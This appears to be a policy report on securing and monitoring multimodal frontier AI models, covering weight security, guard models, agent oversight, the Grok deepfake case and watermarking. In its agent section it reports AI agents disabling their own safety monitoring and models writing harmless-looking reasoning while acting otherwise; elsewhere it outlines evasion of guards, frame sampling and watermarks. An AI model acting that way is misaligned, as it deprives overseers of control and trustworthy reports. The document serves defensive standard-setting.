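All three companies allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less. Google DeepMind can accept security below its recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar abilities or risks. It can also do so if it decides the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

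Under Anthropic's version, competitors' behavior can loosen or tighten the company's commitments. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. But if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match them or wait. If it relies heavily on rivals' weaker safeguards to justify going ahead, its board must approve the decision.

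These clauses have a reasonable basis, since expensive security achieves little if a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from another company. But developers keep the details of their security secret, so it is hard to see how one could know that its security matched another's. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Companies that set their security by each other's could also all gradually weaken it without any of them deciding to. A standard should therefore set a fixed minimum for each threshold and let a developer go below it only after publishing evidence about the rival model. OpenAI's conditions are the best starting point, because outsiders can at least check whether the company made an announcement.

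### Every part of a multimodal model

The company that added live video and speech to its assistant now has several files to protect instead of one large one, and they present different risks.

| Component | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Main network | Use the model's knowledge without filters, typing questions if the encoders are missing |
| Video and audio encoders | Design pictures or sounds that the live assistant will misread |
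| Speech decoder | Generate speech, and perhaps imitate real people, without the main network |
| Guard models, which check inputs and outputs | Practise on a private copy until a harmful request gets through |

The guard models are easy to overlook because they contain no dangerous knowledge, but an attacker with a stolen copy can try a million disguised requests against it without triggering an alert.

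An attacker may also want to change a component without copying it. Replacing the guard model with one that approves everything would disable the filter without changing any other file. RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of security software and regularly comparing the working copies with it. The company could do the same for each set of weights.

To protect its model weights, a company needs an inventory of them. The UK government suggested that developers identify, document and track their AI assets, control versions, and be able to restore a safe version after an attack. For a multimodal model, the inventory should list every encoder, decoder and guard model, with its supplier, its cryptographic hash, the location of each copy and the people who can access it. This requirement would fit naturally in the security guidelines for multimodal foundation models that the International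 Telecommunication Union is drafting. An assessor could check the inventory by searching the company's servers for weight files that aren't listed.

Some parts of a multimodal model need less secrecy than others. If a supplier had already published the company's video encoder, hiding the company's copy would achieve nothing, though the company would still have to check that nobody had altered it. If the company moved its speech decoder onto users' phones to make conversations faster, determined users could extract it, so the company should treat the move as a release.

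None of these frameworks sets a security level for a small voice model, although a stolen one would give a fraudster everything needed for a scam. The protection such a model needs depends on what criminals can already download. A theft changes little if free models copy voices equally well, but it could matter a great deal if the company's model needs three seconds of recorded speech and the free ones need ten minutes. RAND's level 2 seems a sensible minimum for any generator that can convincingly imitate real people once its safeguards are removed.

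### How long a theft takes

Large models have one natural defence, which is that they take a long time to copy. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, a thief needs

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days.

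If a limit on outbound data makes stealing the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model take more than two weeks, the security team has that long to notice. Under the same limit, the weights of an image generator with 10 billion parameters, a hundred times smaller, could be stolen in about 4.4 hours.

Compression shortens both times. A thief can copy a rounded version of each parameter, and models still work fairly well with 4 bits for each. Some large models also divide their work among many specialised parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size.

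| What the thief copies | Trillion-parameter model | 10-billion-parameter image model |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at 16 bits | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| All weights at 4 bits | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours |
| A tenth of the full size | 1.9 days | 27 minutes |

The 10-megabit limit is only an illustration, and RAND's own limits are much stricter. One of its options for level 3 lets researchers run any code on the weights if the total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. For the trillion-parameter model, 1% is 20 gigabytes. The entire image model is also 20 gigabytes, so if the company put both models behind that one limit, an insider could take the image model within a year without exceeding it.

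Setting a separate percentage limit for each model solves that problem but restricts small models too much. At level 4, RAND suggests that everything leaving the protected machines, including answers to users, should add up to no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. The large model could send out 100 gigabytes a year, enough for 50 million text replies of 2,000 characters. The image model could send out 1 gigabyte, or about a thousand one-megabyte pictures, which at three a day is too few for any company to run an image service.

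RAND's other controls also fit text best. One of its suggested interfaces accepts only text, and its monitoring checks for large amounts of non-text output, the only kind an image generator produces. RAND meant its report to cover multimodal models similar to large language models and assumed these models would be large. It warned that limits on outgoing data might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

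A standard could instead require that, for each component that would be harmful on its own, copying a compressed version takes longer than the company needs to detect and stop the transfer. Assessors could measure the company's response time by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size. If the company took two days to stop it, even the trillion-parameter model would narrowly fail under RAND's cautious assumption.

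For an image or voice generator, the company would probably have to rely less on bandwidth limits and more on restricting access, using confidential computing and letting only finished media leave the machine. An insider could still hide pieces of the weights inside pictures. Recompressing every outgoing picture would destroy much of the hidden data, but might not destroy all of it.

### When the developer releases the weights

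Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once they have, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies. A security requirement can still apply before the release and to whatever the developer holds back:

- The developer protects the weights until it has finished testing and someone with authority has approved the release.
- Testers remove the safeguards and train the model further, as an attacker would, and the developer bases its decision on those results.
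- Versions without safety training, and any unpublished decoders or guard models, stay protected.
- The developer publishes a signed hash of each file, so that people who download it can tell whether someone has altered it.

Testers should also try adding new components to a multimodal model. For example, a developer might publish a model that understands speech but withhold the decoder that produces it. Withholding that decoder achieves very little if outsiders can add their own in a week.

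People who favour open release argue that it lets anyone study, adapt or run a model without depending on one company. A hospital, for example, can analyse videos of patients without sending them to a developer. Much of the safety evidence on multimodal models, including most of what Jiang and colleagues found, also comes from open models. Security researchers can look for weaknesses that the developer missed or preferred not to publicise.

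The main argument against releasing model weights is that release is permanent. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can do neither for copies on other people's computers. The UK government warned that wide distribution may be harmful if a model has dangerous abilities or if someone could modify it to have them. The second condition is harder to assess because a developer has to predict what other people will manage to do with the model over several years.

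Supporters of open release reply that one more open model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. This is often true, and it is a good reason to release a model that is well behind the best open ones. The argument is much weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of ability, because later developers will cite that model to justify their own releases. A standard can address this by requiring the developer to name the comparable models and test them in the same way in every modality, since a model might be ordinary at text but far ahead of every open rival at copying voices.

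### Who would enforce weight security

A later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that regimes work less well when the body in charge, the security requirements, the checks or the penalties are weak. It also described three possible regimes for AI and a fourth approach that relies on self-regulation.

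| Approach | Who has to comply | Checks and penalties | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections and government penetration tests; fines or suspension | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the US government | Third-party audits; loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
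| Industry certification | Developers that join | Third-party audits; public loss of the certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None; the government shares intelligence and helps with testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements based on the case studies and interviews. Mitch and colleagues suggest that government enforcement makes sense for people who think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements suit those who expect less harm.

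None of the four approaches works well for small media generators. A law written for high-risk general-purpose models would not cover a voice generator, and federal purchasing rules would cover it only if an agency wanted to buy it. An industry certificate could cover it, but the developers least interested in security would be the least likely to apply for one.

Each frontier developer has said that its safeguards may depend on what its rivals do, and a voluntary scheme leaves those rivals free to do less. This is a strong argument against relying on self-regulation for frontier models. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. Of the four approaches, only government-enforced standards would cover a rival that didn't want to take part, but an American law would not bind a developer in another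 country.

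## Monitoring use and behaviour after release

After release, people may misuse a model, for instance to prepare a fraud. The model may also cause harm its user never asked for. This is more likely when it works as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

The developer finds misuse by examining requests and the accounts that send them. To find misbehaviour by the model, it has to examine what the model did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran. The remedies also differ, because banning a fraudster may protect the next victim, but banning a user whose agent deleted the wrong database leaves every other user with the same agent.

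### One request through the layers

Suppose a user of the company's new assistant points a phone at a failed culture of a dangerous virus and asks aloud what went wrong. The company can stop a harmful answer at several points, the first of which comes before the user speaks.

The UK government recommended identity checks that become stricter as the risk rises. An email address might be enough for everyday questions, while a developer could ask for proof of identity from anyone who wants very high volumes of use, weaker filters or a model with dangerous abilities. For example, it might answer detailed questions about dangerous viruses only for people whose laboratory it has verified.

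A guard model then checks the request before the main model receives it. The guard can block the request, or the system can rewrite it to remove anything harmful. The words "what went wrong here?" are harmless without the video, so the guard has to assess the words and the video together.

If the guard lets the request through, the main model may still refuse because of its safety training. Developers can also add standing instructions or use rejection sampling, in which the model drafts several answers and the system sends only the one scored least harmful. With live speech, drafting five answers requires either five times the computing at once or a long silence. Another guard checks the answer before the user receives it. This guard can catch a request whose clever wording got it past the input filter, because the answer still contains the dangerous instructions.

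Even an unreliable filter helps spot suspicious accounts. If a filter catches 60% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes five attempts has only a 1% chance of never triggering it. If the company suspends an account after three blocked requests, an attacker gets five attempts per account on average and would need about 20 accounts to make 100 attempts, which is why the identity checks matter. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can also split a request into harmless-looking steps or spread the steps across accounts, which a filter that checks one message at a time won't detect.

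Staff review the cases that software can't settle. They judge ambiguous requests better than software does, but they are slower and may see private material. Depending on what reviewers find, the company can warn the user, limit the number of requests, apply stricter filters or close the account. The UK government wanted users to know why they had lost access and to be able to appeal. A virologist, for example, could then send evidence of her job and get her access back.

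If many people are getting harmful answers, the company may need to return to an earlier version of the model or withdraw it. The UK government advised developers to rehearse this and to decide beforehand who can approve it, what kinds of misuse would justify it and how quickly it must happen. Customers also need to know that the company may withdraw a model at short notice, especially if they use it where safety is at stake.

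A company can restrict a multimodal product without withdrawing the whole product, for example by switching off live video and leaving typed questions working. A standard could require the company to practise disabling each input and output separately within a stated time. The assessor would check that the disabled feature had stopped working everywhere, including in old versions of the phone app.

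### How guard models handle each kind of media

Developers build guards in several ways. They can instruct a general language model to label content as harmful or harmless, which is quick to set up but slow and costly when there is a lot to check. A classifier trained for the job takes longer to develop but runs faster. A probe, the cheapest option, is a very small classifier that looks for patterns in the main model's internal calculations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model.

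Probes may have an advantage for multimodal models because a probe in the shared network works on pictures and sounds that the model has already processed, so nothing gets lost in a separate transcript. Developers would still have to show that a probe trained on typed requests works on spoken ones.

The simplest guard for speech checks a transcript, so it can't detect when the assistant imitates a real person's voice. Other guards process the audio directly, but their results vary widely. Jiang and colleagues tested three of them using F1, a score lowered by both missed harms and false alarms. All three scored above 99% on audio versions of a well-known set of harmful requests, but only between 35% and 48% on a multilingual set of toxic speech.

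An image guard should receive the picture together with the typed request or caption, and it needs to read any writing in the picture.

Video guards usually check a sample of frames, and they must process those frames in sequence to follow an action. A guard that works well on speech may be useless on video. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that accepts all four modalities, scored above 99% on the spoken requests but about 1% on video without text.

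The guard has to keep up with the assistant's speech. Suppose transcribing and checking each stretch of speech takes two seconds. If the assistant talks at 150 words a minute and the company plays the audio immediately, the user hears about five words before the guard can cut it off. Delaying the audio by two seconds prevents this but makes conversation awkward. The company could vary the delay by subject, with none for a recipe and two seconds for virology. Each check should cover the whole answer so far, because a sentence may be harmful only when combined with an earlier one.

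### How often to sample video

Suppose a harmful segment lasts half a second and could begin at any point in a video. If the guard checks one frame every two seconds, the chance that a frame falls inside the segment is

0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, or 25%.

Checking twice as many frames doubles the chance, until the gap between frames is as short as the segment. The guard also has to recognise a harmful frame when it checks one. The last column assumes that it does so 80% of the time and that its mistakes on different frames are independent.

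| Sampling | Frames in a ten-minute video | Chance of sampling the segment | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame every two seconds | 300 | 25% | 20% |
| One frame a second | 600 | 50% | 40% |
| Two frames a second | 1,200 | 100% | 80% |
| Four frames a second | 2,400 | 100% | 96% |

If checking 1,000 frames costs ten cents, checking a million of these videos costs $30,000 at the lowest rate and $120,000 at two frames a second. The extra $90,000 raises the chance of detection by 60 percentage points. Going to four frames a second costs another $120,000 and adds at most 16 points, and probably fewer, because neighbouring frames look alike and a guard that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify the next.

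The right sampling rate also depends on whether the video goes to a model or to people. For inputs, a standard can require the guard to receive everything the main model receives. If the main model receives one frame a second, checking other frames adds little protection, while checking only half of the frames it receives lets unscreened pictures through. The input rule doesn't work for generated video, since people will see every frame. There the developer could run a low-compute check for sudden changes on all the frames and send the unusual ones to the full guard.

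Sampling at fixed intervals also lets an attacker who knows the timing place harmful segments between samples. A guard that samples independently of the main model should therefore vary its timing at random.

### Which guards caught the most

Besides testing video generators, Jiang and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to eight existing guards and to PerceptGuard, which they built. Each guard received only the kinds of input it supports, with no transcripts or captions to replace the others. The last column, calculated from their counts, excludes requests that contained nothing the guard could process.

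| Guard | Inputs it used | Share of all requests caught | Share caught when it could process at least part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | Video, with any text | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | Text | 32.1% | 52.8% |
| Nemotron-Guard-3.5 | Text and images | 33.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 35.5% | 58.5% |
| Shieldstral | Text and images | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| SingGuard | Text and images | 59.6% | 67.5% |
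| Qwen3-Omni | All four | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | All four | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| PerceptGuard | All four | 86.1% | 86.1% |

The text guards scored low partly because some requests contained no text. A company could improve these results by transcribing speech and describing pictures for the guard, though the study didn't test this.

A guard that accepts every type of input isn't always the best choice. On requests that combined text and an image, SingGuard caught 96%, compared with 85% for PerceptGuard and 71% for GuardReasoner-Omni. A company might do better with different guards for different combinations of inputs. A standard should therefore require results for each combination as well as the total.

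Adding harmless material made harm harder to detect. In one experiment, the researchers kept the harmful part of a request fixed and increased the number of harmless inputs around it from one to three. Qwen3-Omni's detection rate fell from 79% to 60% and GuardReasoner-Omni's fell from 73% to 56%, while PerceptGuard's rose from 76% to 79%. Hiding a request's purpose also made harm harder to detect. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 86% of direct requests but only about half of the disguised ones.

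Other researchers need to confirm PerceptGuard's lead, because its makers also designed the test and trained PerceptGuard to recognise the same types of attack. Even with that advantage, it missed about one harmful request in seven.

Guards also block harmless requests. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.5% of 550 safe combinations of media, Qwen3-Omni 10% and GuardReasoner-Omni 24%. The researchers made these examples by removing the harmful parts from attacks, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. PerceptGuard also wrongly flagged 43% of 428 harmless pairs of pictures and text chosen because one part could look dangerous alone, and the five other guards tested flagged 56% to 78%.

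Output filters need separate tests. The study's three AI judges labelled 49% of the generated videos harmful by majority vote, while the human experts labelled 76%. A filter built from those three models would have missed at least a third of the harmful videos.

### Reports from outside

Developers will learn of some failures only when an outsider finds them. The UK government wanted developers to accept reports of jailbreaks, leaks of private data, biased behaviour and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model processes. Researchers who report a flaw in good faith also need protection from legal action.

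Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws. These are harder to apply to AI models. Programmers can often repair faulty code, but an AI developer may not know how to fix a jailbreak without weakening the model elsewhere. It is also hard to define in advance what counts as a flaw. The usual practice of publishing a flaw's details after a delay presses the company to fix it, but the UK government accepted that publication may be unjustified if nobody can fix the problem soon. It suggested publishing general lessons and giving the details to authorities and affected organisations.

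A reporting system for multimodal models has to accept original files. If the upload form compresses a picture, it may destroy the subtle changes that made an attack work, and the company's staff will conclude that the report was wrong. Researchers need another way to report illegal images, because sending or keeping them may be a crime. The company could give every output a reference number that authorised staff can use to find the file. It also needs to accept complaints from people without an account, since the person in a fake image may never have used the service.

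A standard could require the company to acknowledge a report within a set time, try to reproduce the problem in every affected modality and record what it did. It should also require a retest after each fix, using variations on the reported attack.

### The Grok images

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how the feature developed. From about April 2025, users of the social network X could ask the @Grok account to edit a picture. In July, a new model kept the faces in edited pictures closer to the originals. Then, on 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had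 posted.

The companies told the commissioner that users got around the safeguards by using harmless-sounding words. A filter for explicit language would miss such requests. An output filter could have caught many of them by comparing the original picture with the edited one and detecting that a clothed person now appeared almost naked. Such a filter can't determine whether the person consented to the edit, so the safer default is to block this kind of edit for any photograph of a real person.

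Nobody knows exactly how many sexualised images people made with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Another estimate in the press was 1.8 million. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the number. When it asked the companies for a count, X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users, and xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images from the separate Grok app and website. Without such a count, a company can't easily tell whether a new filter is working.

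xAI began investigating on 28 December. In January it restricted image editing to paying users, and it later promised proactive monitoring, according to Mullick (2026), in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*. On 15 January the British regulator Ofcom (2026) welcomed a statement from X that it had acted to stop people using the @Grok account to create intimate images. By then, 18 days had passed. On the Center's estimate, people were making more than 270,000 images a day early in that period, so a company that could disable the feature within an hour would have prevented a great deal of harm.

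Even after the restrictions, the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the new limits were also circulating publicly.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in June that the companies had used people's personal information without valid consent. The companies argued that users were mainly responsible for what they made, but the commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. He recognised that they had since added several layers of safeguards but considered the matter unresolved because they had not shown that the safeguards worked. In a news release, the office called for the power to impose fines and issue orders.

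Other authorities have moved at different speeds:

- **Indonesia and Malaysia** blocked Grok, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.
- **Britain** has not reached a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
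- **Virginia and Oregon** sued in November. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.
- **The European Union** has an open investigation into X. Its separate ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect in December, with fines of up to €35 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

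Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needed the new ban or only had to enforce its existing rules. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year, but X produced three reports without assessing Grok and classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Her argument about scope is persuasive, because even a very good risk assessment method fails if a company can leave out the riskiest feature.

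The dispute over whether xAI's safeguards were missing or users defeated them matters for liability, but a standard has to cover both possibilities. It could require developers to test every image-editing feature before release with photographs of consenting adults, using both explicit and indirectly worded requests. It could also require a gradual release, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a way to find problems before everyone has access. If only 1% of users had received the image-editing button and had used it as the rest did, they might still have made thousands of abusive images a day, but xAI could have discovered the problem at a hundredth of the scale.

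### When the model acts as an agent

An agent can cause harm even when its user asks for something ordinary. Suppose an assistant can control a computer by looking at screenshots, and a user asks it to tidy a shared folder. The request would pass every misuse filter, but the assistant might delete someone else's files or follow instructions hidden in a picture on a web page.

Developers limit what an agent can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes sandboxes, which are isolated environments with little or no access to the network or sensitive files. A developer can also require a person to approve certain steps, such as running code, and can limit how long the agent works unsupervised. These controls reduce the damage an agent does when it goes wrong, even if nobody understands why it did.

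Monitoring software looks for actions that don't fit the task. It can also check the agent's written reasoning, which sometimes reveals a plan before the agent carries it out. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else, particularly if training rewards it for hiding its intentions. Probes may help because they don't rely on what the model writes.

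In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). An agent should therefore not have permission to change the software that monitors it or to edit its own logs, and a person should approve any change to either. If an agent works from screenshots, its logs need to include them, because a list of mouse clicks won't show a reviewer that the agent was following instructions in a picture.

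Assessors can test this without waiting for a real incident by having a test agent attempt harmless forbidden actions, such as opening a marked dummy file. They could measure how many attempts the monitor catches and how quickly the agent stops. The test should include some actions that the agent can take only through the screen, because a monitor that reads commands may miss them.

### Privacy and legitimate users

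This monitoring requires records, and the UK government suggested no fixed period for keeping them. It noted that investigators of severe misuse may need logs from several months earlier, but that keeping logs for longer can intrude too much on privacy.

Multimodal logs are much larger and more revealing than text logs. An hour of video at one megabit per second takes up 450 megabytes, about 8,000 times as much as a 54-kilobyte transcript of an hour's speech. The video may also show the user's home, as well as children and visitors who never agreed to the company's terms. Keeping only the transcript would protect them but would prevent investigators from seeing an attack that used a picture.

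One compromise would be to delete ordinary recordings after 30 days and keep transcripts, filter scores and account records for six months. If a filter or a complaint flagged a recording, the company would keep it until the investigation and any appeal ended. It could also keep hashes of deleted files to recognise them later. The exact periods are open to argument, but a standard should require separate periods for media and text, with a reason for each.

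False alarms harm legitimate users, and counting blocked requests towards a suspension can make the harm worse. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests at random, the three-block rule would suspend about 8% of innocent users who make 50 requests each. In practice, the errors may fall repeatedly on the same nurse, virologist or safety researcher, whose work triggers the filter every day. Someone seeking help with self-harm may also lose access when they need it most. The company should therefore examine a blocked user's case more closely before imposing a ban.

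Human reviewers can't handle all the errors. If a guard wrongly flagged 8.5% of a million harmless requests a day, and each flagged request took 30 seconds to review, the company would need about 89 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

Verified access helps people affiliated with an institution more than it helps independent researchers or people without identity documents. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that some verified users who handle sensitive material should have access without detailed monitoring. This would give them more privacy but make a stolen account more dangerous. The UK government proposed "structured transparency", methods that let a developer learn what it needs about misuse while seeing less of each person's data. For example, software could search conversations for signs of an attack and show reviewers only the relevant seconds of video, with bystanders' faces blurred.

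The developer can estimate how many blocked requests were legitimate by having people review a random sample of them. It should also review a sample of requests that passed, since a filter could reduce false alarms simply by blocking less. A standard could require both error rates for every modality, along with the number of appeals, how long they took and how many succeeded. If users who speak to the assistant win far more appeals than users who type, the speech filter probably needs improvement.

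## Marking generated images, audio and video

A company's filters and logs only work while content is on its own servers. Suppose the company adds an image generator to its assistant, and a user makes a realistic picture of a flooded railway station. No filter blocks the request because it is harmless, but two days later strangers are sharing the picture as news. Tracing it to the assistant now depends on how the company marked it.

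In 2023 the UK government recommended research on watermarks and on databases of a model's outputs. Developers now also rely on signed provenance metadata, which the government did not list as a separate method.

### How the marks work

A watermark is a faint pattern spread through the content itself. In a very simple version, software uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 to each pixel, then makes the pixel one brightness level lighter for +1 or darker for −1. Nobody notices a change of one level in 255. To check a picture, a detector regenerates the pattern from the key, subtracts the average brightness from each pixel, multiplies each result by the pattern's value for that pixel, and takes the mean. The result is close to 0 for an unmarked picture and close to 1 for a marked one.

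How reliably the detector can tell them apart depends on the number of pixels. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels, the random error in the mean for a picture of a million pixels is

50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05.

The watermark's signal is then 20 times the error. A detector that requires a signal of five times the error would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 3.5 million. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, the signal is still 10 times the error, provided the detector can work out which part of the pattern remains. At a hundredth of the area, the signal is only twice the error, which is too weak for the detector to flag.

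Modern watermarking systems use neural networks to add and detect a pattern. The best known is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text.

Provenance metadata is stored in the same file as the image. The generator writes a short record, which might state which AI system made the image and when. It adds a hash of the image and signs the whole record with a private key. C2PA calls the hash a "hard binding" because it ties the record to those exact bytes. Software that reads the record recalculates the hash and checks the signature. It does not examine the image for signs of AI, as IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news media, points out. The software can confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the record is true.

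With an output database, the developer keeps a hash of everything the model generates, and outsiders can check whether a picture matches. The UK government liked hashes because the developer doesn't have to store users' pictures, and it suggested common standards so that one search could cover every developer. A hundred million hashes of 32 bytes take up only 3.2 gigabytes. To find edited copies, the database needs perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes but can also match unrelated pictures. If unrelated pictures match once in a billion comparisons, a search through 100 million entries has almost a 10% chance of a false match.

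Detectors that look for traces of generation need no cooperation from the developer, but they provide weaker evidence than watermark detectors. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that somebody deliberately added, so its designers can calculate how often a match would occur by chance. A trace detector is trained on examples from known generators, and a new generator may leave different traces. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Their scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older benchmarks.

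Relying on even a fairly good trace detector is risky when most pictures are real. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are generated, with a detector that catches 90% of generated pictures and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. The detector will flag 90 generated pictures and 495 real ones.

### What happens to one picture

The picture of the railway station starts with a watermark, signed metadata and an entry in the company's database.

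| What happens to it | Signed metadata | Watermark | Database match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user saves the original file | Survives | Survives | Exact |
| Someone crops it in an ordinary editor | Lost or no longer valid | Usually survives, unless little of the picture is left | Perceptual only, and weaker |
| A messaging app compresses it | Often stripped | Usually survives | Perceptual only |
| Someone photographs it on a screen | Lost | Uncertain | Uncertain |
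| Someone reposts the photograph | Already lost | Depends on the damage so far | Depends on the damage so far |

Cropping breaks the hard binding because the bytes change. An editor that supports provenance metadata can add a new signed record of the crop and keep the old one, but many editors don't support it. Watermarks can survive heavy cropping. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) reports detecting its watermark in more than 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, with fewer than one false alarm in a million.

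Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August* notes that metadata is easily lost when a user takes a screenshot or uploads the picture to certain platforms. Google designed SynthID to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, according to Rijo. A photograph of a screen is a harder test than a screenshot because it adds tilt, glare and interference between the screen's pixels and the camera's. It can also produce misleading metadata. Some cameras sign their pictures, so the new file could contain a valid record that a camera took it, even if the image on the screen was generated.

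The damage also accumulates. If a watermark had a 95% chance of surviving each of five steps, and the chances were independent, it would survive all five only 77% of the time.

Someone trying to remove a watermark can do much more damage than ordinary sharing does by accident. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several image watermarks without access to their detectors, by disrupting the patterns of fine and coarse detail that robust watermarks depend on. Afterwards, even the most resistant watermark tested was detectable only 43% of the time.

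### Audio, video and text

Audio can be played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, much as an image can be photographed from a screen. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine watermarks against 22 types of distortion, including physical ones, and none withstood them all. Marking cloned voices is particularly difficult in phone calls, which carry no file and therefore no metadata. A traditional phone line also transmits only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any part of the watermark outside that range is lost.

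A video has many frames, which gives a detector more chances to find a mark, but its soundtrack can be separated from its pictures. If a company marked only the pictures, someone could take a cloned voice from the soundtrack and use it elsewhere without a mark. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice, developers were expected to coordinate the marks on video, audio and text so that the AI's involvement could still be detected after someone replaced one part, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

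A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. At each step, the system uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and slightly favours one half. Favoured tokens would make up about 50% of ordinary text but might make up 65% of marked text. An unmarked text of 200 tokens would reach 65% by chance less than once in 50,000 times, but one of 50 tokens would do so about once in 60, so short answers are hard to mark reliably.

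Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text to comply with EU rules. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes the writing worse. Google DeepMind has good evidence supporting the experts. In 2024, it compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality.

### The technical standards

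The main specification for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls the signed records Content Credentials. The coalition prefers to reuse established technology (C2PA, 2025). Its signatures use the same type of certificate as secure websites, and its records use a container format that is already an ISO standard. C2PA (2026) reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications.

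The C2PA specification uses ISO components, but that does not make the whole specification an ISO standard. In 2025 ISO was preparing its own edition, numbered 22144, while the coalition continued to revise its text, whose version 2.3 is dated 5 January 2026 (C2PA, 2026). A requirement to "support C2PA" should therefore name the edition, because otherwise two companies could comply with different texts.

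*JPEG Trust*, an international standard that ISO/IEC published in January 2025, sets out a framework for recording the authenticity, provenance and integrity of media files. It is now due for revision. It overlaps with Content Credentials, and an ISO/IEC draft includes an annex on how the two relate. The draft also covers trust profiles and trust reports. A newspaper could use a profile to list what it requires of a photograph, such as a valid signature, and the report would show whether a file met those requirements.

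ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lead the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, whose members include C2PA, the JPEG group and the human-rights organisation WITNESS. The collaboration does not write standards. It released two papers in July 2025, according to Digital Forensics Magazine's *AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration launches two papers* (2025). One surveys existing standards and the other advises policymakers on using them.

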